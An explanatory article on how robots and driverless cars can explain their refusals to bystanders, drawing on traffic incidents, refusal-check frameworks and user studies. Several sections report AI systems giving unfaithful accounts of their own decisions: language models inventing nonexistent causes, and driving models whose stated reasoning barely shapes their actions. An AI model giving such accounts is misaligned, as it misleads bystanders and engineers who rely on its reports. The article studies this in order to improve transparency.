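# How robots and automated vehicles can show bystanders why they refuse to act

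## What a refusal looks like from outside

When a robot or automated vehicle does not do what people ask or expect, it may have a fault or it may be refusing. In a refusal, the software has evaluated the action and decided against it, for example because a car is coming or because the action would break the law. Calling this decision deliberate does not imply that the machine has a mind. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes deliberate non-compliance from malfunction or operating error, and argues that a machine able to refuse must also be able to justify itself to the person who gave the command. Other people nearby also see the machine not acting, and may have only seconds to decide how to respond.

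In May 2026, Emily Offenkrantz, a driver in California, spent about 50 minutes at a traffic light, stuck behind two driverless Waymo taxis that stayed put through about ten green lights. In *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move*, Wilson (2026) recounts from her video how she called 911 and learned that someone had already reported the cars and that an officer was coming. "Is the officer gonna argue with a ghost?" she asked. One of the taxis then began to reverse towards another vehicle, which opened a gap. A woman from the car behind got out and directed Offenkrantz through it.

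The reason the taxis stood still is unknown. Wilson's outlet, the car site Motor1, asked Waymo for comment, but the article includes no answer. Without an explanation, reporters implied causes through their wording. Wilson wrote that the cars "simply refused to move", which is a figure of speech and not evidence of a refusal. *Glitched Waymos Trap California Woman in Hour-Long Traffic Nightmare* (Josan, 2026) described a glitch, also without evidence. Guessing Headlights' *Woman Trapped by Two Rogue Waymo Robotaxis for Nearly an Hour* called the cars "unable or unwilling to move", which is as much as the known facts support.

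Several situations would have looked identical from the driver's seat behind. The taxis might have refused to go because their sensors had picked up a danger. They might have had a fault, like the ten or so robotaxis that stopped at once in the traffic lanes of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and could not clear the road (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, *When Stopping Fails*, 2026). They might have been yielding to each other or to somebody out of Offenkrantz's view. Or they might have been waiting for remote staff, as Waymo cars did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when a backlog of confirmation requests left some of them frozen, InsideEVs reported. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the remote operator in such cases signals the safest action without taking over the driving, and the car then typically proceeds. Such a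 wait is a borderline refusal, since the software has declined to go on alone but has not ruled the action out.

Refusals look alike partly by design. When an automated vehicle's system determines that it can no longer operate safely within the conditions it was built for, the vehicle slows down, pulls over or stops, and may switch on its hazard lights. Engineers call this safety concept the minimal risk condition. Sensor trouble, bad weather or a mechanical failure can trigger it. Tandon and colleagues list a 2024 case from Austin in which several vehicles pulled over as a precaution during a storm and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Drivers caught behind them saw stationary cars in the way, as did drivers behind the North Beach vehicles, which could not move.

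Robots that move among pedestrians raise the same difficulty. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. In one clip, a robot halts directly in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. Both groups stop too. When the robot doesn't move for a few seconds, they walk round it, one group on each side. Just as they do, it sets off again into the new path of the mother and child, who have to hurry to get past. The robot had not been yielding to them. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem: people cannot tell whether a stopped machine is yielding to them or is stuck.

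People in that hall had to rely on an implicit cue, meaning information they read from ordinary behaviour such as slowing or turning. An explicit signal is a light, sound, word, symbol or gesture that a machine produces to communicate. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026), a review of 620 publications, reports that pedestrians in today's traffic rely mainly on implicit cues from vehicles, such as slowing, stopping and edging forward. Those cues largely carry over to driverless cars, but eye contact and a driver's hand gestures do not. A halt is therefore the cue bystanders are most likely to use, but it could have nearly any cause. Hazard lights are an explicit signal, but they hardly narrow down the cause, since a vehicle may switch them on whatever its reason for stopping.

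### Two kinds of refusal

In one kind of refusal, a machine declines a person's order. Slavkovik and colleagues use the example of a robot guide dog at a pedestrian crossing. The pedestrian light is green and the blind owner says "go", but the robot stays where it is because a driver is about to run the red light. The owner knows what the order was and when it was given, and the robot can reply at a natural point in the conversation.

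In the other kind of refusal, nobody has given the machine an order, but people nearby expected it to move. A delivery robot stays at the kerb after the signal changes, or a taxi stays at the line on green. Onlookers may have different expectations. The driver behind the taxi wants it to go, while a pedestrian stepping off the kerb wants it to stay. To explain itself, the machine would first need to estimate what these people thought it was going to do.

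When a guide robot refuses its owner's order to cross on green, the owner knows that it has refused. A pedestrian waiting alongside may not have heard the word "go" and may see only a robot that does not cross. A spoken reply such as "car coming" would inform them both, whereas a tug on the handle would inform only the owner.

Theoretical work on machine refusal deals mostly with explicit commands. Slavkovik and colleagues confine their analysis to them, and Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also starts from a human instruction that the machine overrides. A driverless taxi takes instructions from its passenger and its operating company, but nearly everyone else on the street only has expectations of it. An explanation that suits someone whose instruction was refused may therefore not suit these bystanders.

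### What a bystander has to work out

A bystander who sees a machine not acting has to work out whether the inaction is deliberate, what the machine is refusing to do, why, and what to do next themselves. They can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right.

People readily see a decision where a robot has made none. *Playing the Robot's Advocate* (Rudaz and Licoppe, 2025) draws on recordings of visitors to a Paris science museum talking with Pepper, a humanoid robot. When one visitor asked for a joke, the robot kept dancing and said nothing. Two companions behind him suggested that it had not finished its dance and that he was disturbing it. The robot then said that anyone who wanted it to stop dancing could tell it to. He did, and it replied that it could not stop because it was not dancing. Everybody laughed, and a companion called this "trolling", as if the robot were teasing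 him, though its speech system did not track its movements. The consequences were minor, as the visitor only wasted a command and missed a joke. Mirsky notes that a machine with no autonomy, which cannot disobey, may also seem rebellious to an observer when it misinterprets an instruction.

The opposite mistake, taking a refusal for a malfunction, could do far more harm. Mirsky describes a guide dog's refusal to step out as a trained safety mechanism rather than defiance. If a robot guide refused to cross on a green light because a car was coming, a stranger who thought it was broken and led its owner across would take them both into the car's path.

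It is hard to tell what a stationary machine is declining to do, because it may have been about to take any of several actions. At an airport, Brown and colleagues watched a cleaning robot head for a small gap in a café queue. The people there moved apart to let it through, but it stopped. After a second or two, one of them widened the gap further, evidently thinking it was still too narrow. The robot's steering wheel spun one way and then the other, and the robot turned and went round the far side of the queue, where a third person had to step out of its way. The width of the gap turned out not to be the problem, and the attempt to help had disturbed the whole queue.

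A bystander can see that a robot will not cross but misunderstand why, and so offer the wrong help. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), a design study, drew on 177 TikTok videos of people's encounters with delivery robots and identified three typical predicaments. People are blocking the robot and need to make way, the robot needs someone to press the button at a traffic light, or it is physically stuck and needs a push. A bystander who thinks a robot is stuck when it only needs the button pressed may push it towards the traffic.

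The most dangerous mistakes bystanders make are about what they themselves should do next. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) summarises an analysis of 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street. A self-driving car slows, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. They reasonably conclude that it is letting them cross, but as they step out, it starts to move. They jump back onto the pavement while the person in the back seat shouts an apology.

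That family needed to know whether the car would stay stopped, but not why it had stopped. Offenkrantz needed to know the reason, or at least how long the vehicle would stay there, because a wait for remote staff might end within a minute while a broken-down vehicle would stay until somebody came to fetch it. How much explanation bystanders can use thus depends on where they are standing. None of these incidents is a confirmed refusal: the museum robot misfired, the airport robots had trouble navigating, and the car in the video failed to yield properly. They are evidence of how people interpret inaction in general. People will probably understand a real refusal no better if it gives them the same cues.

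### Why bystanders are harder to inform than users

A bystander is a person near the machine who does not operate it, has had no training on it and may not have chosen to deal with it. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, call much the same group "incidentally copresent persons" and point out that most of them form their impressions from brief, unplanned encounters that they did not start.

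Bystanders tend to have little experience with robots. Zeng and colleagues asked 345 people in Germany and Japan how often they had used robots, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 6 ("almost daily"). The averages were 2.34 in Germany and 1.93 in Japan. At the airport, the cleaning staff knew the robots, could take over the controls and could watch a colleague ring the manufacturer. Passengers met a particular robot once and had only their ordinary sense of how things move in a crowd, so a code of coloured lights that a cleaner learns in a week would be no use to them.

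Bystanders also have no direct way to contact the operator. A Waymo passenger can reach the company's support staff from inside the car, as Guessing Headlights observes, but Offenkrantz, who was outside it, could not. A user's app can also show a long explanation with a map and let the user ask again. An explanation for a bystander has to fit on or around the machine and work in the time available, which was a few seconds in the airport hall. Tran and colleagues similarly say that vehicle displays must work for people with no training or shared context, often under time pressure.

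Bystanders also lack the background knowledge a user would draw on to interpret a refusal. Someone who does not know what a robot is there for can hardly tell when it is not doing something it would be expected to do. Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025), in *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, put two rolling rubbish bins, steered by hidden researchers, into a New York plaza without signs or briefing, and analysed 274 encounters and interviews with 65 individuals or groups. People responded to the idea of robot bins and its social implications as well as to what the bins did. They wanted details of the deployment because these would have changed how they dealt with the machines.

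The last difference is that bystanders have no authority to override the refusal. An override is an authorised person's instruction to act despite the refusal, and Slavkovik and colleagues reserve it for the user who issued the command, who must show authorisation and accept liability. In their scheme, people nearby matter mainly as a reason to deny the override. The user should not be able to force compliance when it would endanger others, such as workers near an industrial robot, because those people cannot consent to the risk. This protects bystanders from a machine that acts, but gives them no say over one that stands still in front of them, so an explanation that ends in "confirm to proceed" is not meant for them.

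### From cause to response

Communicating a refusal to a bystander involves five elements: cause, message, channel, interpretation and response. The cause is the machine's actual reason for not acting. The message is the part of that reason the machine conveys, and the channel is how it conveys it, which may be through movement, gesture, light, sound, speech or a display. The interpretation is what the bystander concludes, and the response is what they then do.

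The guide robot at the crossing refuses to move because its sensor readings lead it to predict that a car will not stop. No one on the pavement could use all of that information, so the designers have to choose whether the robot should signal that it is staying, that a car is coming, or which side the car is coming from. People within earshot can hear a spoken "car coming", and people who are looking can see the robot turn its body towards the car. A stranger beside the owner may take either signal as a warning and step back, or dismiss it as unimportant and step out.

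The links can fail independently. The museum robot's channel worked, since everyone heard the sentence, but the message did not match what its arms were doing. The family at the kerb saw the stationary car clearly but drew the wrong conclusion. Even a correct interpretation does not guarantee a useful response. According to Josan, Offenkrantz later explained that there had been no room to squeeze between the taxis and that concert traffic had filled the road behind her. With a sign on the nearest taxi giving the true cause, she would have known whether to wait or call for help, but she still could not have moved until the other car backed up.

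## How the machine identifies its reason

Before a guide robot can say "car coming", its software has to establish that it stayed at the kerb because of the car, rather than a flat battery or an unclear order. How difficult this is depends on how the machine makes decisions. A robot that checks each order against written rules can store the rule that stopped it. A neural network trained to drive may leave no such record, and a program that explains the network's behaviour afterwards may give a plausible reason rather than the actual one.

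### Five tests for an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, listed five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it. If the order fails one of them, that condition is the robot's reason for refusing. The table applies the conditions to a delivery robot that someone has told to cross a road. The replies are invented.

| Test | Question | Reply if the order fails |
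|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how to do this? | "I don't know how to use this crossing." |
| Physical capacity | Is it physically able to do it? | "The kerb is too high for my wheels." |
| Priority and timing | Can it do it right now? | "I have another delivery to finish first." |
| Social role | Does its role oblige it to do this? | "I only take orders from my operator." |
| Permissibility | Would doing it violate a norm? | "Crossing now could hurt someone." |

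Missing knowledge and missing physical capacity are capacity reasons, meaning the machine is unable to do the task. Social role and permissibility are norm reasons, which are based on a moral, social or legal rule. Priority fits neither category well, because the robot could do the task without breaking a rule.

A robot that checks only whether it can carry out an order will obey some orders it should refuse. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, gives examples. In one, a stranger in the street says "please follow me", and the robot does. In another, a contractor asks for one more plank for the floor, and the robot tears one off the neighbour's fence. The contractor was entitled to give orders and meant no harm, so only a check on whether the action itself was permissible would have prevented the damage. According to Scientific American's *Why Robots Must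 Learn to Tell Us "No"*, this check should also cover needless damage to the robot.

### From a failed test to a sentence

Briggs and Scheutz built the tests into DIARC, the software that Tufts University uses to run robots that converse. In their demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands near the edge of a table and a person tells it to walk forward. The robot starts its walking routine, which first switches on its sonar. The sonar detects no surface ahead. The component that manages the robot's goals marks this one as failed and records that there is no support ahead and that this is why the move failed. The dialogue component then looks up the stored reason and puts it into a sentence: "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." If it had found no stored reason, the robot would have said only that it could not do it.

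The person repeats the order, and this time the robot doesn't start the routine. The stored fact about the missing support now triggers a rule that walking forward might harm the robot. That makes the action unsafe, so the robot is allowed to decline. It replies, "But, it is unsafe." When the person promises to catch it, the robot agrees to walk.

The hazard was the same both times, but a different check detected it, so the robot's wording changed. Someone who heard only the second reply would learn that walking was unsafe but not why. The word "cannot" in the first reply is also misleading, because the robot was able to walk off the table. A bystander who hears "cannot" from a robot at a kerb may try to help it across.

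The researchers had written the function that turned causes into sentences by hand, and they offered the dialogue as a proof of concept. A later version generates the reason from the robot's own rules. In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) describe four checks: whether the speaker is authorised, whether the robot is capable, whether it is obliged or permitted to act, and whether the action conforms to its norms.

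In one dialogue, a person asks the robot for a mug. The robot has stored the fact that the mug belongs to Ravenna, and it has a rule that using something without its owner's permission is improper. It has no record of Ravenna's permission, so it concludes that it should not hand the mug over. Its reply starts with that conclusion, "I should not give you the mug", and then gives the two conditions that triggered the rule, which are that the mug is Ravenna's and that the robot needs her permission. This explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the actual cause of the decision, because the software builds the sentence from the same facts and rule that blocked the action.

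The software can also trace a refusal to a single step. For example, a person teaches a robot with a wheeled base to do a squat by listing the moves: raise your arms, crouch, stand up, lower your arms. When the person asks for a squat, the robot checks each move in turn and refuses because it does not know how to crouch.

In another dialogue, a person tells a robot holding a knife in its raised arms to let go. The robot reasons that letting go is unsafe because someone is in front of it and the knife could harm them, but it says only that releasing the knife is unsafe. Scheutz and colleagues leave out the steps in between for brevity, and the robot could give them if asked. The short answer suits the person giving the orders, but a passerby would find it more useful to hear that the knife could hit whoever is in front of the robot.

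The authors concede that a robot will often lack the time to work through the consequences of an order. They suggest that it should then either refuse as a precaution or say that it has not checked everything. If it refuses for lack of time, the faithful explanation is "I haven't been able to check" rather than "it is unsafe."

### Feasible, safe, acceptable, efficient

Slavkovik and colleagues arrange the checks differently. In their request life cycle, the machine checks in turn whether an order is feasible, safe, acceptable under legal, ethical and social norms, and an efficient use of its time. An order can fail the last check because the machine has something more important to do or another machine is already responsible for the job. Slavkovik and colleagues say Briggs and Scheutz overlooked the robot's own schedule, though Briggs and Scheutz's test of priority and timing seems to cover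 it.

The safety check stops the robot guide dog from crossing on a green light. It is less clear which check applies to the nurse robot described by Slavkovik and colleagues. A patient asks it for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest and that patient's own robot is too far away. The nurse robot goes to the emergency instead of fetching the water. Slavkovik and colleagues label this case "priority", which suggests the efficiency check, but they also group it with the guide dog as a case where obeying would lead to serious harm. The choice of check affects what the robot can tell a visitor. If the efficiency check rejects the order, the stored reason may be only "busy with another task", which the visitor could take for indifference. If the safety check rejects it, the robot can explain that another patient is in danger.

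They also distinguish three kinds of answer. An account traces what the machine tried and what happened as a result. It suits orders that proved infeasible, where the machine may be unable to identify why it failed. An explanation gives the reason for a decision. A justification must also show why the machine could not have decided otherwise. Justifying a safety refusal requires a safety analysis, justifying one based on efficiency requires details of who is responsible for what, and justifying one based on a norm requires both the norm and its purpose. The user needs this information to judge whether to override the refusal.

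Running every check on every order would be slow, so Slavkovik and colleagues consider shortcuts. The simplest is a fixed list of orders, situations or people that the machine always refuses. This is easy to build, but the only reason the machine can identify for its refusal is a match with the list.

### A delivery robot at a red light

Suppose an operator tells a delivery robot to cross a road. The pedestrian light is green, but a car approaching from the left is not slowing for its red light.

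Under the five tests, the robot knows how to cross, its wheels and battery are in order, it has nothing more urgent to do and its role obliges it to obey the operator. The order fails on permissibility, because crossing could cause harm. In the life cycle of Slavkovik and colleagues, the order is feasible but not safe, and the checking ends there. The robot never gets as far as the law, which would have allowed it to cross. A record of the decision might look like this:

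| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Order | "Cross", from the authorised operator |
| Signal | Pedestrian light green |
| Detected object | Car on the left, 40 metres away, 50 km/h, not braking |
| Detection confidence | 94% |
| Prediction | Car reaches the crossing in 2.9 seconds; robot needs 6 seconds to clear it |
| Rule applied | Do not enter a lane that a vehicle will reach before the robot has left it |
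| Action declined | Enter the crossing |
| Action taken | Stay at the kerb |

The values are invented, but the Tufts robots store the same kinds of information: a fact from the sensors, a rule, and the action that the rule blocks. From this record, a robot could explain itself by saying, "I'm staying because a car is coming." To justify staying, it would add that the car will arrive in three seconds and that the robot needs six to cross. The robot has little to give an account of, since it never tried to cross.

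The sequence of the checks matters if a passer-by, rather than the operator, tells the robot to cross. Under the five tests, the command now fails on social role. A robot that stops at the first failure would reply that it only takes commands from its operator, and would not mention the car to a person who may be about to step in front of it. The Tufts system also starts with authorisation, although it allows for following a stranger's good advice. Slavkovik and colleagues count social role as a norm and put safety ahead of norms, so their robot would find the car first, which makes their sequence better for bystanders.

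The record also shows the difference between a faithful explanation and a true one. "I'm waiting for the light" would convince anyone who had not looked at the signal, but it would be unfaithful, because the light played no part in the refusal. If the detected car was really a reflection in a shop window, "a car is coming" would be false but still faithful, since the detection did cause the robot to stay. That explanation would mislead the people at the kerb but point an engineer to the faulty detector. An unfaithful explanation can mislead the engineer as well. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that registers a cyclist, classifies it as a static sign and reports "no obstacles ahead". Engineers reading that report would look for the wrong fault.

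### Reading the reason from the decision process

A real robot's log may hold dozens of values, most of them irrelevant to any one decision. One way to find those that mattered is to change them and see whether the decision changes. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) do this in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* for robots that run on a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions that the robot works through repeatedly. Their software saves snapshots of the tree and the robot's situation. When someone asks why the robot did one thing instead of another, the software alters stored values, recalculates what the robot would have done and reports the alterations that lead to the other action. For example, the car is a reason the delivery robot stayed where it was if the robot would have crossed without it, but the battery level is not a reason if the robot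 would have stayed at any level.

A test of the method simulated a robot that runs memory exercises with a person, using a tree of 33 nodes and 26 variables. One trait of the simulated person, such as attention or frustration, was changed at the start, so that the true cause of any difference in the robot's behaviour was known. The behaviour changed in 196 of 200 runs. The method included the true cause among its reasons every time, and took about half a second on average.

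They then gave the same information to two language models, together with examples of correct explanations. Phi4, the smaller model, named the true cause in 6% of its explanations with a simple prompt and 20% with a fuller one. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 45% and 53%. In 188 of 190 runs with the simple prompt, Phi4 cited variables that did not exist. Average response times ranged from about 2 to 24 seconds, and at the slow end the car would have left the crossing before the explanation was ready.

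The comparison somewhat favours the tree-based method, which should score perfectly because it searches the same rules that produced the behaviour. The method also assumes that nothing happens by chance, needs people to specify how the variables affect one another, and sometimes returned as many as 37 reasons for one decision. Both language models were small enough to run on a single desktop computer, and today's best would surely do better. Love and colleagues say that splitting the work among several model calls might also improve the results. Their figures are evidence that a language model can invent reasons even when given the full log, but weaker evidence of how often current models do so.

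*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a language model invented far less when it was given the path of decisions behind an action. Describing only the situation sometimes led to more inventions than giving no information about the agent's behaviour, apparently because the model was more cautious without any. A sensible design lets the rules find the reason and the language model phrase it. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a design, in which formal reasoning over a structured description of the robot's experience supplies the content, and a language model makes it concise and answers follow-up questions.

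### Rationales that only sound right

All of these methods need explicit rules, and many machines have none. Some learn how to behave by watching people or getting feedback from them. Briggs and colleagues point out that such a system cannot justify a refusal by citing a principle, because it never stored one.

One early response was to stop trying to report the machine's real reason. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a network to explain moves in *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They had 60 people play and say aloud why they made each move, which yielded more than 2,000 explanations. The network learned to produce similar sentences for a given position and move, for example that the frog had gone forward because nothing was in its way. The paper states that these rationales need not reveal how the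 agent decided, and that the method gives up accuracy for speed and ease of understanding.

They then asked 128 people to rate rationales alongside videos of the game. The generated rationales scored well above randomly chosen ones for understandability and for how well they justified the move. However, the moves in the videos came from human players, so the ratings could not show whether the network had captured a machine's reasons. In a second study of 65 people, 48 had more confidence in an agent whose rationales drew on the whole board, and 15 preferred rationales based on the area around the frog. Yet a program could play well while seeing only that smaller area, so the more popular rationales could mention things it had never taken into account without viewers being able to tell.

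A made-up reason for hopping onto a log in a video game does no harm, but at a real crossing, a machine that falsely says it is "waiting for the light" could persuade a stranger that it is safe to go as soon as the light turns green. Scheutz and colleagues warn that systems with no access to their own workings can be "outright 'deceptive'" when they produce explanations after the fact.

### Testing the stated reasons of driving models

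Some recent vision-language-action models for driving take in camera images, write a sentence or more about what they are going to do and why, and then plan a path. A sentence such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian" could provide the record of their reasons that learned systems otherwise lack, but it is faithful only if the plan depends on it.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested this by changing the meaning of the model's own text while keeping the images the same. For instance, they changed the text to say that the way was clear and the car should carry on, then measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the text and compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

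Of the four models, Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to a change of meaning, but the edits moved its path only 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Two others, AutoVLA and ORION, averaged about 3%. Deleting their text or replacing it with filler had a much larger effect, about 16%, so these models needed some text but made little use of its meaning. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so 19% of its effect is still a real effect, but it is much less than one would expect if the sentence were the reason for the plan.

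The researchers also checked whether each model's path matched its stated direction. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. The measure may explain some of the mismatches, because it recorded which side the path ended on, and a slight nudge to the right on a road that bends left can still end on the left. The results show that words can match a model's direction without having much influence on it. AutoVLA's words usually matched but had little influence, while Alpamayo-1.5's matched less often but had more influence.

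*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) summarises a driving-simulator experiment which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning causally shapes its actions and that ORION's does not. Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak, but both tests found a stronger link in Alpamayo 1.5 than in ORION.

A model may also misjudge which objects in view matter. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) sort the objects in a street scene by their effect on the car. A green light may cause it to drive on. A pedestrian beside the crossing has no effect yet but would have one by stepping out, and a parked car off to the side has none. They tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about such scenes. The best answered 70.6% correctly, although most questions had only two possible answers, and four models did worse than chance. Across the models, accuracy on these questions did not correlate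 with accuracy in predicting the path a car should take if the scene were different. A model with this weakness might attribute a stop to the most noticeable pedestrian when something else had caused it.

Training can bring a model's stated reasoning closer to its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) first compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes, one from before and one from after training that rewarded better driving. The planned paths often improved even where the stated reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a model with a reward for reasoning that fitted the scene, was consistent from step to step and matched the action. Its faithfulness score was 4% higher than with the best existing method and 18% higher than with training on path error alone. However, the score measures consistency,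 which they show is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because a model can compute its path in some other way and still produce reasoning that fits.

Evidence from language models outside robotics is more encouraging. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict what a language model would do, with and without seeing its explanation of its own behaviour. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Self-explanations can evidently carry information about a decision, though most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong. None of these studies tested refusals specifically. The driving tests come closest, since some of the edited sentences were decisions to stop.

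Written reasons may also become rarer in vehicles. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, notes that spelling out the reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, which is a motive for moving the reasoning into the network's internal states, where nobody can read it. Briggs and colleagues mention an older arrangement in which a separate component vetoes any action from the decision-making system that breaks an explicit rule. If this component stopped a driving network from entering the crossing, it could log the car, the rule and the blocked action, just as the delivery robot does. But if the network had already decided to stay where it was, the component would have nothing to veto or log.

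## Choosing what to say and when

Even when the software can identify the reason for a refusal, designers must still decide what the robot should say about it, how bluntly and when. In most of the relevant experiments, people watched videos, read short scenarios or played a game, so the results are better evidence of what people like to hear than of what they can use at a kerb.

### When a robot has two reasons

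A robot may refuse a request both because it would be wrong to comply and because the robot is physically unable to. In an example from *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), Alice has forgotten her computer and asks a Pepper robot to bring her Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess his laptop password. Helping her break into the laptop would be wrong, and the robot's arm motors are too weak to carry the backpack.

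If the robot mentions only its weak motors, Alice may conclude that it has no objection to the plan and that a stronger robot would help her. If it says only that the plan is wrong, she may believe it can carry a backpack, and may ask it to fetch hers the next day. Giving both reasons prevents both mistakes, but it takes longer, and mentioning the motors can make the break-in sound less serious.

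To find out which reply people prefer, Hanson and colleagues showed 97 Americans videos of a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing between two people, one of them asleep. The other person told the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Across the nine possible requests, the cup's contents determined how wrong the act was, and the movement determined how hard it was for the robot. Each participant saw three requests and, after each one, watched four possible replies, chose the one they preferred and explained why.

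Every reply began "I cannot do that", and one of them ended there. Another added a norm reason, for example that the coffee would harm Gabbie and that this would be really wrong. Another added a capacity reason, which was a 10%, 50% or 100% chance that the robot would fail to push, drop or throw the cup accurately. The last gave both reasons. The participants made 291 choices:

| Preferred reply | Push | Drop | Throw | All requests |
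|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm reason alone | 47 | 40 | 45 | 132 |
| Both reasons | 37 | 47 | 42 | 126 |
| Capacity reason alone | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| No reason | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |

People wanted to hear the norm reason in 89% of the choices, and they split almost evenly over whether the robot should add the capacity reason. Their choices did not depend on how difficult or how wrong the act was. Even when the robot was certain to fail, people wanted the capacity reason alone in only five of 97 choices.

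People who wanted only the norm reason tended to find the robot's abilities irrelevant. One wrote that its throwing ability "should not be the decisive factor" in whether it throws liquid on people. Among those who wanted both reasons, one pointed out that a user might later ask the robot to throw something away and should know that its aim is poor. Others thought the person would stop insisting once they knew the robot could not do it.

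The experiment probably understates the value of the capacity reason to a bystander. Before the videos, the researchers told participants that pushing was somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible, so participants learned little from the capacity reason, whereas a stranger in the street would not already know this. In the pushing videos, the robot also cited only a 10% chance of failure, which is a weak reason to refuse. The norm reason was easier to justify, since participants rated even the requests with an empty cup as fairly wrong, at 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Hanson and colleagues add that people under time pressure may prefer a shorter reply than people watching videos at home.

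When a robot has two reasons not to move, leaving out one could be more dangerous than leaving out the other. Suppose a delivery robot stays at a kerb because a car is coming, and the kerb is also too high for its wheels. If it mentions only the kerb, a helpful stranger may lift it down into the path of the car. If it mentions only the car, the stranger will wait for the car to pass and then wonder why the robot still doesn't move, which wastes some time but endangers nobody. The robot should therefore mention the car first, and the kerb once the road is clear.

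A robot can also imply something false before it gives any reason. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) describes a person who tells a robot to punch "the student" when two students are in view. Many robots are programmed to ask at once which one the person means. The robot would refuse in either case, but its question suggests that it is willing to punch one of them. In earlier experiments, people who watched exchanges like this afterwards thought that the robot would find the act more acceptable, and found it more acceptable themselves.

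In their solution, the robot simulates every possible meaning of the order before it speaks. If exactly one meaning is both permissible and feasible, the robot says it is assuming that one and acts on it. If several are, it asks only about those. If none is, it explains why it cannot do any of them. They tested this version with people and report that it solved both problems. The same precaution would suit a delivery robot with two crossings in front of it. If it asks "which crossing?" while cars are speeding towards both, anyone who overhears may infer that one is safe.

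### How blunt to be

A refusal can embarrass the person who gave the order, particularly if the machine refuses because the order was wrong. Linguists call this a threat to the person's "face", meaning their wish to have others' approval and to act without interference. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, proposed that the threat should be proportional to the offence, so that a robot answers a minor lapse mildly and a serious one harshly.

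In one study, 58 people watched videos of a Pepper robot teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks the robot either for a hint about how to win or to check whether the absent student's wallet has any money in it. The robot responds either with a mild question about whether the student should be asking this or with a rebuke that it is wrong to ask. According to the paper, a reply that doesn't match the seriousness of the request can make the robot seem too polite, too direct or too harsh, and less likeable. The evidence on likeability is thin, because a statistical model in which the request and the reply each had a separate effect fitted the ratings slightly better than one that also took account of how well they matched.

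Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) write in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* that politeness norms depend heavily on gender. A sentence that sounds firm in one synthetic voice may therefore sound rude in another.

Robots also seem to have a narrower choice of polite phrasing than people do. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, compared four styles of refusal, but with only 31 students from one engineering university. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, repeated the experiment online with 200 people. In their videos, a robot helps two people, Sam and Riley, to build circuits. While Sam is out of the room, Riley makes an improper request, which ranges from tampering with the codes for their pay to playing a harmless prank on Sam. The robot's reply takes one of four forms:

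- a plain, direct statement;
- a formal statement, with an apology or a reference to the rules;
- a chummy remark that appeals to belonging to the same group;
- a vague hint that hides the criticism.

The results supported what the researchers call bounded proportionality, meaning that the robot should refuse worse requests more firmly but keep to the plain and formal styles. Participants found the indirect styles uncanny, irritating, or at odds with the norms of working together.

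Most bystanders have not asked for anything improper, so the robot has no offence to match with its tone and no reason to scold them. When a pedestrian walks up behind a stationary robot, "a car is coming" gives the norm reason as a fact about the road. "Crossing now would be wrong" gives the same reason but judges whoever wanted to cross. The first message is also short, and it is plain and direct, as the participants preferred.

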